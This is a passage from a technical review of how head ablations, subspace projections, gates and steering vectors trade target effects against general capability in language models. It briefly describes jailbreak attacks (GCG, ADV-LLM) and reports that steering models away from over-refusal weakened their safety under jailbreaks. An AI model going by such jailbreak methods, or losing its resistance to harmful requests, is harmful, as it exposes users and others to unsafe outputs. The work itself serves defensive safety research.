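The choice of heads also needs a control, and comparing the chosen heads with heads from anywhere in the model can be too easy a test. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Juli Huang, 2026) studies the heads that GPT-2 Small uses to copy a repeated sequence of words. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn, selected the five with the largest effects on 100 examples, and measured their effects again on another 100. Four of the five were in the first two layers, where removing almost any head might do more harm than in later layers. For the control, Huang therefore replaced each selected head with another from the same layer, and repeated this 1,000 times.

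| Heads removed, one at a time | Average fall in log-probability of the correct word |
|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

A fall of 0.412 means that the probability of the correct word typically drops by about a third. None of the 1,000 draws in either control came close, so these heads matter for copying, but it is much less clear whether they matter more for copying than for other tasks. Huang subtracted each head's effect on an arithmetic task, which left an advantage of 0.139. Random heads matched or exceeded this in about 8% of draws. In a larger rerun, the advantage shrank to 0.056, and random heads matched it in about 27% of draws. The two controls looked strict but showed only that the heads were important, and adding the arithmetic task raised the possibility that they are important for everything the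 model does.

Removing a random subspace of equal rank is also an imperfect comparison, because it may change the head's output far less than the edit being tested. In a 64-channel head, a random direction contains on average 1/64 of the output's squared length, or 1.6%. If the chosen direction contains 20%, projecting it out changes the output about 13 times as much, measured by squared length. The random edit could then seem harmless simply because it is smaller. This may partly explain why removing a random subspace barely affected the models in the LEACE experiments.

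One way to equalise the size is to keep the change that the original edit makes and turn it in a random direction. The edit subtracts $z(I-M)$ from the head output. With a random rotation matrix $Q$, the control is

$$z' = z - z(I-M)\,Q$$

A rotation preserves length, so the control changes $z$ by as much as the original edit at every token. This holds for both gates and subspace edits. The output projection may still stretch the two changes differently, so the engineer can rescale the control until both edits have the same average disturbance $D$ after $W_O$. The control no longer has the form of a projection or a gate, so it supplements the other controls.

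### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy can't reveal damage on a test where the model already gets every question wrong. GPT-2 Small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic problems right before any edit, so its accuracy couldn't fall. But removing one of the five selected heads still made the model worse at arithmetic. It lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.27 (0.412 minus the advantage of 0.139), which typically means a drop of about a quarter in probability.

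On the copying task, the same model got 99.5% right. When accuracy is this high, it can still show a large loss, but it can miss a smaller one, because a word whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 is still the model's first choice. Huang therefore used log-probability on both tasks. This is a useful addition to accuracy, but it only measures the probability the model assigns to a given correct answer, not what the model would write on its own.

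A test can't detect much damage if the model already scores near the floor, which on multiple-choice tests is the score for guessing. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on four models, including Gemma-2-2B. Without steering, Gemma scored 29% on MMLU, only four points above guessing, and 0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. No method changed either score by more than a point, but this is very little evidence that steering is safe, because the scores had little or no room to fall. The mathematics score was zero mainly because Gemma didn't follow the required answer format. When Goyal and Daumé graded more leniently, they did find similar performance with and without steering.

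### Editing the wrong numbers, and replacing them with the wrong value

Software for transformers usually joins a layer's head outputs into one vector, multiplies it by the full $W_O$, and returns the product. In GPT-2 Small, the second head occupies positions 65 to 128 of the joined vector. A programmer who wants to remove that head may mistakenly set positions 65 to 128 of the *returned* vector to zero. The code runs without an error because both vectors have the same length, but every number in the returned vector combines the outputs of all 12 heads. The edit therefore removes part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the second head's in place.

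Huang found this error in existing code and measured its consequences. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the faulty and correct methods were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

The same mistake would ruin a channel gate or a subspace edit, since both depend on the coordinates of $z$. Both should be applied at the input to $W_O$. A short automatic test can confirm that the edit changes only the intended head's values there, and that switching it off restores the original output exactly.

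Even when the edit is in the right place, the result can depend on whether the activation is replaced with zero or with the head's average output. An amateur researcher found this in Gemma-2-2B while looking for the head that drives a feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activity by 57%. Replacing that head's output with its average raised the activity by 7%, and no other head in that layer produced a substantial fall either. The exact percentages come from a single run, but the zeroing result alone would have suggested that one head drives the feature, which the averaging result contradicts.

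Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, met the problem on a larger scale. They compared heads that become active when a model learns long step-by-step reasoning with heads that were active only in the model before that training. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing five heads of either kind with their averages lowered the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from about 60 to about 50. The two groups looked the same. For their main experiments they zeroed heads instead:

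| Heads set to zero | AMC score, 1.5B model | AIME 2024 score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 40.0 |
| Reasoning heads | 59.0 | 53.3 |
| Heads from the earlier model | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| Heads used for general-knowledge questions | 0.0 | 50.0 |

Zeroing separates the groups in the smaller model, but that doesn't make it the more accurate method. Park and colleagues chose it partly because averages are hard to define for open-ended mathematics, where prompts differ in length and content, and they treat their results as evidence only about complete removal. In the last column, the AIME 2024 score rose by 10 to 13 points whichever heads they removed, a gain of three or four problems out of 30. Without control groups, a researcher might have concluded that the reasoning heads were hurting the model's performance.

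For a comparison of subspace edits and gates, the lesson is to give both the same reference point. A gate normally shrinks channels towards zero, while a subspace edit may shrink directions towards the average output $m$. The gate can use the average as well:

$$z' = m + (z-m)\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$$

Otherwise a difference in damage might come from the treatment of the average and have nothing to do with channels or directions.

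### What broad evaluations found

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* summarises several projects in which steering consistently made models perform worse, often by a lot. It also says that many papers either don't measure this loss or measure it in ways that understate it. It recommends at least testing models on small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring perplexity on high-quality text. Two larger evaluations from 2026 suggest that these tests can miss most of the side effects.

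Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two are subspace edits. One projects out a difference of class means throughout the model, and the other does the same with a nonzero reference point. The remaining three add vectors, and none of the five targets individual heads. The researchers steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, invent fewer facts, or show less social bias, then looked for changes on 18 datasets.

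Their score for side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root-mean-square change across the datasets that the edit wasn't aimed at. On the reasoning tests it stayed below 2% in every case, so a check of reasoning alone would have passed nearly all of these edits. On social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, and on moral and political judgements, it exceeded 10% for Llama and reached about 5% for the other two models. In the worst individual results, some social behaviours got worse by up to 76%, and steering against invented facts moved political answers between 25% to the right and 28% to the left, depending on the model.

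The entanglement score can also hide a large drop on a single dataset. If the result on one of 16 datasets falls by 40 points and the others don't change, the score is only 10. The score also ignores whether a result rose or fell, so an improvement counts as a side effect. For this reason, Siu and colleagues publish the results for each dataset, which are more informative than the score.

They also report the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, which has the weakness described above. In Qwen, one of the vector-adding methods had a ratio of 8.37 for reducing bias, compared with 4.62 for projecting out the refusal direction, even though the bias edit had much less effect. No bias edit closed even 20% of the gap to a perfect score, while the refusal edit closed more than half.

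The results depended heavily on the strength settings. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering on refusal and invented facts became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. They then applied the edits only to prompts resembling the target. For refusal, these conditional edits were as effective as the unfiltered ones, with side effects close to the filtered level. This nearly matched comparison favours conditional edits. For bias, the comparison favoured unconditional edits, because many ordinary prompts also met the condition.

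Goyal and Daumé studied models that refuse too much, such as one that won't explain how to make a prop knife for a play. They chose each method's strength to maximise the difference between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with two of the five methods, in percentage points:

| Test | No steering | Add difference of means | Project out a direction |
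|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, harmless requests (PHTest) | 84 | +8 | +9 |
| Compliance, harmless requests (ORBench) | 43 | +15 | +57 |
| MMLU | 55 | −7 | −1 |
| GSM8K | 45 | +5 | +2 |
| Safety, harmful requests | 97 | −4 | −3 |
| Safety, harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55 | −28 | −25 |

The first five rows look reassuring, but the last shows that safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they steered models to rely more on a supplied document. Benchmark scores held up, but irrelevant text misled the models more easily.

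The table also shows how hard it can be to match methods on target effect. The two methods have nearly the same effect on PHTest, but on ORBench projecting out has almost four times the effect of the other. Whether they count as matched depends on the test, so a fair comparison has to state which test it uses. Similarly, Goyal and Daumé report smaller losses under jailbreaks and only moderate gains in compliance for the projection method, as one would expect from any weaker edit.

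Their evidence that general abilities survive is also limited. They used 500 questions per test, and even the 7-point fall on MMLU in the table was not statistically significant, so a real loss of several points could have gone undetected. One method did clear damage, cutting Qwen's MMLU score from 62% to 33% while raising compliance on PHTest by only 4 points.

Work on social bias shows that an average score can mislead even about the behavior that steering targets. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs, and this was not visible in aggregate scores. For example, suppose a model gives 50 stereotyped answers, 30 unstereotyped ones and 20 irrelevant ones. If steering turns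 15 of the irrelevant answers into unstereotyped ones, the bias score improves because the stereotyped share of relevant answers falls from 63% to 53%, but the model still gives 50 stereotyped answers.

Pooling scores for different kinds of bias can also hide an increase in one of them. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) describes an audit that reduces one kind of bias and then tests for four, using 976 examples about race, 827 about professions, 242 about gender and 78 about religion. If an edit made the religion score 20 points worse without changing the others, the average over all 2,123 examples would move by only 0.7 points.

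## Which edit preserves more general capability?

No experiment discussed here compares the damage from a projection and a channel gate applied inside the same heads and tuned to the same target effect. The closest comparison is in an appendix to *Steer2Edit*, where rescaling single directions lowered benchmark accuracy by 7.5 points and amplifying channels lowered it by 19.5, for about the same gain in safety. That favours editing directions, but the two edits differed in several other ways.

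The remaining evidence is indirect because it compares each kind of edit with something else, usually the addition of a steering vector. It better supports a different conclusion, that edits tend to do less damage when they change only the relevant parts of the model, and only when the unwanted behaviour is present.

### Rank-one edits and channel amplification

Sun and colleagues wanted LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to refuse more harmful requests under two jailbreak attacks, GCG and ADV-LLM. Both attacks add text to a request to make refusal less likely. GCG finds this text with a gradient-guided search, while ADV-LLM, the stronger attack, trains a language model to write it. They measured general capability as the average accuracy on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), CodeMMLU (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

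Their edit rescales what a head writes along one direction of the residual stream. If the head writes $o = zW_O$ and $v$ is the steering direction, scaled to length one, the edited head writes

$$o' = o + \frac{\lambda}{c}\,(o v^\top)\,v, \qquad c = \lVert W_O v^\top\rVert$$

This is a subspace edit with a single direction and $s = 1 + \lambda/c$. The strength $\lambda$ depends on $g$, the cosine of the angle between $v$ and the head's average output:

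$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\,0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\rho$ and $\alpha$ are tuning settings. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the edit leaves heads with $g$ between −0.16 and 0.16 unchanged. A head with $g = 0.3$ gets $\lambda = 3.5$, and one with $g = -0.3$ gets $\lambda = -3.5$. If $c = 5$ for both, the edit multiplies the first head's contribution along $v$ by 1.7 and the second's by 0.3. This amplifies heads that push towards refusal and weakens heads that push against it. The same method can edit individual MLP neurons.

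For comparison, the researchers ran their own version of AUSteer, which multiplied every selected channel by 6 in the settings below. They also tested inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds a vector to the outputs of selected heads. All figures are percentages.

| Edit | Refusals, GCG | Refusals, ADV-LLM | Average refusals | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 29.8 | 49.9 | 35.5 |
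| Rank-one edits | 95.1 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 28.0 |
| AUSteer, 2,000 attention channels | 81.9 | 93.0 | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| AUSteer, 100 MLP channels | 83.9 | 70.6 | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| ITI, 192 heads | 83.6 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 9.0 |
| ITI, 96 heads | 81.6 | 59.4 | 70.5 | 27.2 |

The rank-one edits and the attention version of AUSteer are within a point of each other on average refusals, but the rank-one edits did 13 points better against GCG, and AUSteer did 12 points better against ADV-LLM, the stronger attack. Judged on ADV-LLM alone, AUSteer had the larger effect on refusals, so the accuracy comparison is no longer between methods with similar effects.

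The channel edit was also far from ordinary soft gating. It amplified 2,000 channels sixfold, and the experiment didn't include turning channels down. AUSteer's developers edited at most 100 channels in their main experiments and found that accuracy fell when they edited more. Sun and colleagues also tuned the methods unequally, searching 32 settings for AUSteer but 125 coarse and up to 125 refined settings for their own method. The rank-one edits could use MLP neurons as well as heads. The researchers acknowledge that each method chose its own components, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the operation.

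At moderate strength the advantage may disappear. Linear interpolation between the unedited model and the rank-one result gives 30.2% accuracy at 77.2% refusals, exactly matching AUSteer's result with 100 MLP channels. Losses often grow faster as an edit gets stronger, so a weaker rank-one edit could do better than this estimate, but confirming that would take a measurement.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from models refusing harmless questions or ignoring the answer format, rather than from lost knowledge. This probably happened with ITI on 192 heads, where the model scored 11.5% on CommonsenseQA, well below the roughly 20% expected from guessing among five options. Sun and colleagues checked for excess refusals with about 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. The unedited model refused 60.1% of them, compared with 66.4% for the model with rank-one edits and 65.8% for the model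 with a steering vector. However, the rank-one edits raised refusals of harmful requests to 88.1%, while the steering vector raised them only to 60.5%. Sun and colleagues didn't test AUSteer for excess refusals.

### Rescaling compared with a nearly constant push

In the same paper, Sun and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. The rank-one edit normally changes a head's output in proportion to what the head already writes along $v$. In one variant, they made the change depend instead on how closely the head's output aligns with its own average, and kept the rest of the edit the same, including the rule for choosing heads and strengths. This alignment varies less with the input, so the variant behaves more like adding a constant vector.

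Each cell gives the target score followed by benchmark accuracy, both in percent. The target score measures refusals for the first two models and a preference for true answers for the other two.

| Model | Rescaling | Nearly constant push |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 88.15 / 28.00 | 87.90 / 21.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73.15 / 40.16 | 77.45 / 34.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 56.97 / 44.41 | 55.75 / 44.71 |
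| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 53.06 / 62.71 | 50.37 / 25.29 |

On LLaMA-2, the target scores were almost equal, and rescaling preserved 6 more points of accuracy. On LLaMA-3, it preserved 37 more points and had a slightly larger target effect. There was no real difference on Gemma, and on Mistral the variant had both a larger effect and a larger loss. This is decent evidence that scaling a head's existing output is safer than adding a vector to it regardless of the input. But soft gating also scales existing activity, so the result favours both kinds of edit over adding a vector and doesn't show which of the two preserves more capability.

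How much a rank-one edit reduces general capability varies greatly between models. On LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the edit raised average refusals from 66.6% to 97.0% and lowered benchmark accuracy by 16 points, from 51.8% to 35.7%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, it raised refusals from 73.9% to 98.2% and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, from 76.6% to 76.0%. Because the effect depends so much on the model, comparing a projection in one model with a gate in another would mean very little.

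The labels used to find the direction can also affect how much general capability an edit preserves. To make LLaMA-3 more truthful, the researchers had one language model judge which of its answers were true, then repeated the procedure with a different judge. Their labels matched on 84% of the answers. With the first judge, truthfulness rose from 40.3% to 53.1% and benchmark accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. With the second, truthfulness rose to 50.6% and benchmark accuracy rose slightly, to 66.3%. The second edit was somewhat weaker, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

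### Removing one ability with low-rank weight changes

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) tried to remove individual abilities, such as translation or commonsense reasoning, from Llama-3.2-1B. They froze the model and trained a rank-two LoRA update for each attention and MLP weight matrix. The training objective shrank the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so that the model could no longer distinguish them.

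The objective also penalized large and widespread weight changes, as well as changes to the model's activity on ordinary text. This last penalty averages the squared length of the change that the edit makes to each layer's activity. It is very close to the disturbance $D$ used earlier to compare edits, but here the researchers trained against it instead of calculating it afterwards.

The comparison methods each measured the importance of components differently, then added noise to the ten most important components. For each task, the table shows the comparison method that lowered accuracy most. The capability score is average accuracy on 24 tasks. The unedited model scored 0.50 and had a perplexity of 11.1.

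| Ability removed | Low-rank edit: accuracy drop | Perplexity | Capability | Noise: accuracy drop | Perplexity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.20 | 11.2 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 12.3 | 0.45 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 11.2 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 27.1 | 0.18 |
| Indirect object | 0.43 | 11.2 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 104 | 0.04 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.28 | 11.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16.6 | 0.38 |
| Analogies | 0.20 | 11.1 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 15.3 | 0.38 |

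Fu and colleagues didn't match the target effects, but this matters less than usual because the low-rank edit had the larger effect and the smaller loss in every row. Weakening it to match the noise's effect would probably make its loss even smaller.

The main weakness is the comparison with noise, which is neither a gate nor a projection and wasn't trained to spare other abilities. The low-rank edit's training objective rewarded sparing them. A fair test of gating would train channel gates with the same objective on the same examples and measure how much worse they did, if at all.

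A low-rank weight change isn't necessarily a subspace edit either. Projecting two directions out of a head's output changes $W_O$ by a rank-two matrix, but so does closing two channels. LoRA can also learn changes that are neither, because it can read one direction and write along an unrelated one. The experiment shows that a small, trained weight change can remove part of an ability with little loss of general capability, but it gives little evidence about which kind of small change is best.

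The target effects are also uncertain. Each task had 200 to 400 questions, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for the final test, so a drop of 0.20 corresponds to four to eight questions. Commonsense accuracy fell by 0.21 at rank two but only 0.03 at ranks one, four and eight. A separate table gives a drop of 0.36 for the same model and task. The capability scores come from far more questions, about 1,200, and the largest change in any of the six models tested was a loss of 0.03.

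### Weakening a toxicity subspace

In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of a subspace edit. They had each model continue 2,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. They scored each continuation with a classifier and masked one token at a time to see which tokens made it toxic. For each of these tokens, they calculated the direction in the final hidden state that would most increase the token's probability. An SVD of these directions gave the toxicity subspace.

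As the model generates text, the edit removes a fraction $\beta$ of the hidden state's component in the subspace, which is the same as rescaling that component by $s = 1-\beta$. The researchers chose $\beta = 0.5$ for Mistral-7B. In tests on that model, toxicity kept falling as $\beta$ increased, but perplexity rose sharply once $\beta$ reached about 0.7.

The table compares each model before and after the edit. Benchmark accuracy is the average over seven tests of reading, commonsense and science.

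| Model | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Benchmark accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.39 → 31.39 | 7.71 → 9.19 | 69.6 → 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.29 → 25.94 | 8.96 → 12.18 | 68.6 → 68.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.89 → 36.21 | 13.35 → 15.31 | 55.4 → 55.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.25 → 53.93 | 30.01 → 30.16 | 43.3 → 43.3 |

According to the paper's conclusion, toxicity fell without an increase in perplexity, but perplexity rose by 19% on Mistral-7B and by 36% on its fine-tuned version. GPT-2 Medium kept its abilities because the edit had almost no effect.

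The stable benchmark scores don't rule out damage to the model's general abilities. All seven tests are multiple choice, so they can miss a decline in the quality of the text the model writes. The edit also acts after the last layer, where it can change the choice of the next word but can't disrupt the intermediate calculations for that word. Editing a head in the middle of the model affects all the layers above it, so it could change the scores on these tests more.

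The comparison methods were DETOX, which projects toxic subspaces out of the weights, and EigenShift, another detoxification method. Neither is a channel gate. On Mistral-7B, DETOX left toxicity at 34.78% with a perplexity of 8.94, so it reduced toxicity somewhat less than the new edit but also raised perplexity less. EigenShift left toxicity at 34.60% with a perplexity of 11.60 and lowered benchmark accuracy to 66.3%. It did worse than the new edit on every measure. On GPT-2 Medium, however, DETOX cut toxicity to 24.49%, while the new edit failed.

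Singh and colleagues also tried a different kind of gating, using a classifier to decide when to apply a stronger projection.

| Edit to Mistral-7B | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.39 | 7.71 |
| Last layer, always on | 31.39 | 9.19 |
| Several layers, always on | 32.73 | 8.49 |
| Controlled by a classifier | 28.60 | 8.58 |

The classifier-controlled edit removed more toxicity than the always-on edit to the last layer, and it raised perplexity by 11% rather than 19%. The smaller increase makes sense because the researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which should rarely trigger a strong edit if the classifier is good. Here the projection worked better with a gate than alone, so choosing between the two may be unnecessary.

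### Gates that decide where and when to steer

The strongest numerical case for gating comes from Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*. Their gates work differently from the soft gates discussed so far. They control which coordinates of the residual stream receive an added steering vector, so closing a gate leaves a coordinate unchanged instead of shrinking it. The gates are also binary. The edit is

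$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,(m_{\text{sep}} \odot m_{\text{post}}) \odot v$$

where $h$ is the residual stream after layer 15, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. The factor $g(h)$ comes from an existing method that decides how strongly to steer at the current token. The researchers tried two such methods. CAST switches steering on when the activation lines up with a chosen direction, and DSAS scales the steering by the output of a probe.

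The separability gate, $m_{\text{sep}}$, selects coordinates that carry information about the behaviour. For each coordinate, Fereidouni and colleagues calculated the AUROC between toxic and non-toxic examples, which is 0.5 for a coordinate that carries no information. They kept a coordinate only if its AUROC was more than seven standard deviations from 0.5, where one standard deviation is

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_1+N_2+1}{12N_1N_2}}$$

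and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of examples. With 5,000 examples of each kind, the gate closes for any AUROC between about 0.46 and 0.54. With 700 of each, the closed range widens to between 0.39 and 0.61, because chance differences are larger in small samples. This gate is static.

The posterior gate, $m_{\text{post}}$, checks whether a coordinate currently shows the unwanted behaviour. It uses two normal distributions, one fitted to the coordinate's values on toxic text and the other to its values on non-toxic text. The gate opens only if the current value is more likely under the toxic distribution. If the toxic and non-toxic averages are 2 and 0 and the spreads are equal, a value of 1.6 opens the gate and a value of 0.3 closes it.

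To compare methods, the researchers set a capability budget. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences could rise by at most 5%, and the average probability of the correct MMLU answer could fall by at most 3% of its original value. They tried a range of strengths for each method and reported the lowest toxicity within the budget. These are the results for Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters:

| Edit | Toxic outputs (%) | MMLU probability | Perplexity |
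|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 0.586 | 16.06 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 0.573 | 15.76 |
| DSAS with separability gate | 2.06 | 0.571 | 16.34 |
| DSAS with posterior gate | 1.26 | 0.572 | 15.29 |
| DSAS with both gates | 0.48 | 0.569 | 16.54 |

Each rate comes from 5,000 outputs, so toxic outputs fell from about 326 without steering to 176 with DSAS and 24 with both gates added. This test limits the loss and compares the target effects, the reverse of the usual matched comparison. This is also a fair way to compare edits, but they don't all reach the limit. The version with both gates came closer to it than plain DSAS, which might have done slightly better with finer steps in strength.

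The row with only the posterior gate mostly avoids this problem. Its toxicity was less than half that of plain DSAS and its perplexity was lower, while its MMLU probability was almost the same. In plots of capability against toxicity at many strengths, the gated edits always had equal or lower perplexity at the same toxicity.

The improvement was smaller in other settings. On Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters, adding both gates to DSAS lowered toxicity from 4.06% to 2.32%, and adding only the posterior gate lowered it to 1.86%. Another task was to steer the models away from seven everyday concepts, such as clouds and football. On Gemma-3, DSAS alone left 68.0% of the original mentions within the budget, and adding both gates lowered this to 53.1%. On Qwen-3, the figures were 66.4% and 59.2%. In all eight combinations of model, task and token-level method, the best version included the posterior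 gate.

None of these comparisons includes a projection. The gates improved an edit that would otherwise push every coordinate, including those already in their normal range for non-toxic text. A projection has less of this problem if its reference point $m$ is the average for non-toxic text, because it then hardly changes activations near that average. A posterior gate would therefore probably help a projection less, though it could still stop the projection from pulling back activations that are unusually far on the non-toxic side.

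### Location and operation

Singh and colleagues edited the final hidden state, Fereidouni and colleagues edited a middle layer of the residual stream, and Fu and colleagues edited weights throughout the model. Comparing their results directly would not separate the effect of the operation from the effect of its location.

*Steering at the Source* most directly addresses where to intervene. It uses the similarity of activations in each layer and the contribution of each head to identify three attention heads that control a model's persona and writing style. Steering only these heads controlled the persona with much less harm to coherence than steering the residual stream. The paper attributes this to the residual stream mixing features from many components, so that steering it also amplifies unrelated features. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is fully informative only if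 both interventions change the persona equally. Coherence is also only one part of general capability.

Editing attention heads can still harm general capability. In the ITI results, adding vectors to 192 of LLaMA-2's 1,024 heads reduced accuracy far more than adding them to 96. The low damage from steering three heads may be due as much to their number as to their location.

The best place to edit also depends on the behaviour. For safety, Sun and colleagues found that editing only attention heads worked nearly as well as the best combined edits, while editing only MLPs worked less well. For shortening a model's reasoning, edits to attention heads had little effect, and most of the reduction came from many small changes to MLP neurons. A projection or gate inside heads would be a poor choice for that behaviour, and the extra strength needed to compensate could make either operation look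 harmful.

An edit can also protect other abilities so thoroughly that it barely changes the target behaviour. Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit, a method for changing individual facts, to make LLaMA-2 refuse harmful requests. The method restricts a weight change to directions that ordinary prompts don't use, and they applied it to a single MLP layer. Benchmark accuracy fell by only half a point, but average refusals rose by just 0.4 points.

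In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026) contrasts removing a subspace with removing heads. Using only the weights, he scored how well the directions each component writes line up with the directions other components read. From the scores for all heads, he derived a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Deleting it destroyed 82% to 96% of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

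The scores also sorted heads into communities that communicate strongly among themselves. Removing one community destroyed 94.7% of a model's ability to copy from its context, about as much as deleting the subspace. This community contained all five known induction heads, but also two of the three name movers that help the model identify indirect objects, so removing it would probably affect that task too. Deleting the subspace leaves every head in place, but no component can use the two deleted directions. The percentages measure only the loss of the target ability, so they can't show which deletion does less harm to other abilities.

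### The main results side by side

The table lists the main quantitative results. The first two rows come closest to a matched comparison of the two operations. In both, the edit strengthened refusals instead of removing an unwanted direction or closing a channel.

| Source | Unit edited | Operation | Model | Target effect | Capability change | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Selected heads and MLP neurons | Rescaling one direction | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Refusals 49.9% → 88.2% | Benchmark accuracy 35.5% → 28.0% | Nearly, on average refusals |
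| Sun and colleagues, AUSteer | 2,000 attention channels | Multiplying by 6 | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Refusals 49.9% → 87.5% | Benchmark accuracy 35.5% → 16.0% | Nearly, on average refusals |
| Fu and colleagues | Attention and MLP weights | Trained rank-two change | Llama-3.2-1B | Translation accuracy down 20 points | Capability score 0.50 → 0.49; perplexity 11.1 → 11.2 | No; compared with noise |
| Singh and colleagues | Final hidden state | Halving a subspace | Mistral-7B | Toxicity 50.39% → 31.39% | Benchmark accuracy 69.6% → 70.0%; perplexity 7.71 → 9.19 | No; compared with other detoxification methods |
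| Fereidouni and colleagues | Residual stream, layer 15 | Adding a vector through two gates | Gemma-3 4B | Toxicity 6.52% → 0.48% | MMLU probability 0.586 → 0.569; perplexity 16.06 → 16.54 | On maximum capability loss; compared with ungated addition |

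## Why can a narrow edit still damage other abilities?

An edit that removes only two directions from a model can still change several behaviours, because behaviours often share directions. Unintended changes can also come from how functions are split among heads, a badly chosen direction, and how later layers respond to the edit. These causes affect projections and gates to different degrees.

### Behaviours that share directions

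Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured spillover between different kinds of refusal. They collected 100 requests from each of five categories that safety policies usually forbid. They gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow its policies strictly, and recorded the difference in the residual stream at the last token. For each category, they used an SVD of these differences to find a two-dimensional subspace.

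The five subspaces looked very similar at first because each encoded the general decision to refuse or comply. To see what else they shared, Sharma and colleagues pooled the data, found the two principal directions that best tracked this decision, and projected them out. The remaining overlap averaged 0.27 to 0.67 in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On this scale, identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0005.

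They then projected one category's subspace out of the residual stream and measured the change in the refusal margin, which is the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying.

| Model | Change for the same category | Average change for other categories | Change with a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

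A change of 3.71 in the log-odds of refusal shifts the odds by a factor of about 41. In all three models, the average effect on other categories was more than 90% of the effect on the intended one.

Much of this spillover probably occurred because the researchers projected out subspaces that still included the shared directions for the general decision to refuse. All five categories are also forms of refusal, so the result is good evidence that an edit aimed at one kind of refusal will affect others, but little evidence about effects on knowledge or mathematics.

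The spillover was also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing one category's subspace greatly changed decisions about two others, while the reverse edits had little effect. Overlap alone can't explain the asymmetry, since it is the same in both directions. Large effects occurred mainly when two subspaces overlapped and the removed one was also close to the decision directions.

Sharma and colleagues report broadly similar patterns for jailbreaks, for sycophancy, and in three models with 24 to 70 billion parameters. But the correlation between overlap and spillover varied from about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B to 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, and Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. An engineer therefore can't predict the damage from overlap alone.

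Behaviours can share channels too. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) steers models by adding a fixed amount to selected channels of the head outputs, before the output projection. Ernst and colleagues used 256 channels at a time to make Gemma-2-9B write about a given concept. Across 150 varied concepts, 81 channels appeared in more than 80% of the interventions. They suggest that these common channels help the model express concepts in text generally, so closing one to suppress a single concept could affect many others. AUSteer, by contrast, selected mostly different channels for different tasks.

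A projection loses much of its advantage when a useful ability depends on the same direction as the unwanted behaviour, because removing that direction also removes the ability's signal from the head. A whole-head gate that weakens the direction equally does the same harm and also weakens everything else in the head. However, it doesn't change the direction of a useful signal that partly overlaps the target, as a projection can. A conditional gate could avoid the harm, but only if the unwanted behaviour and the useful ability occur on different inputs.

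### Heads with several jobs, and jobs with several heads

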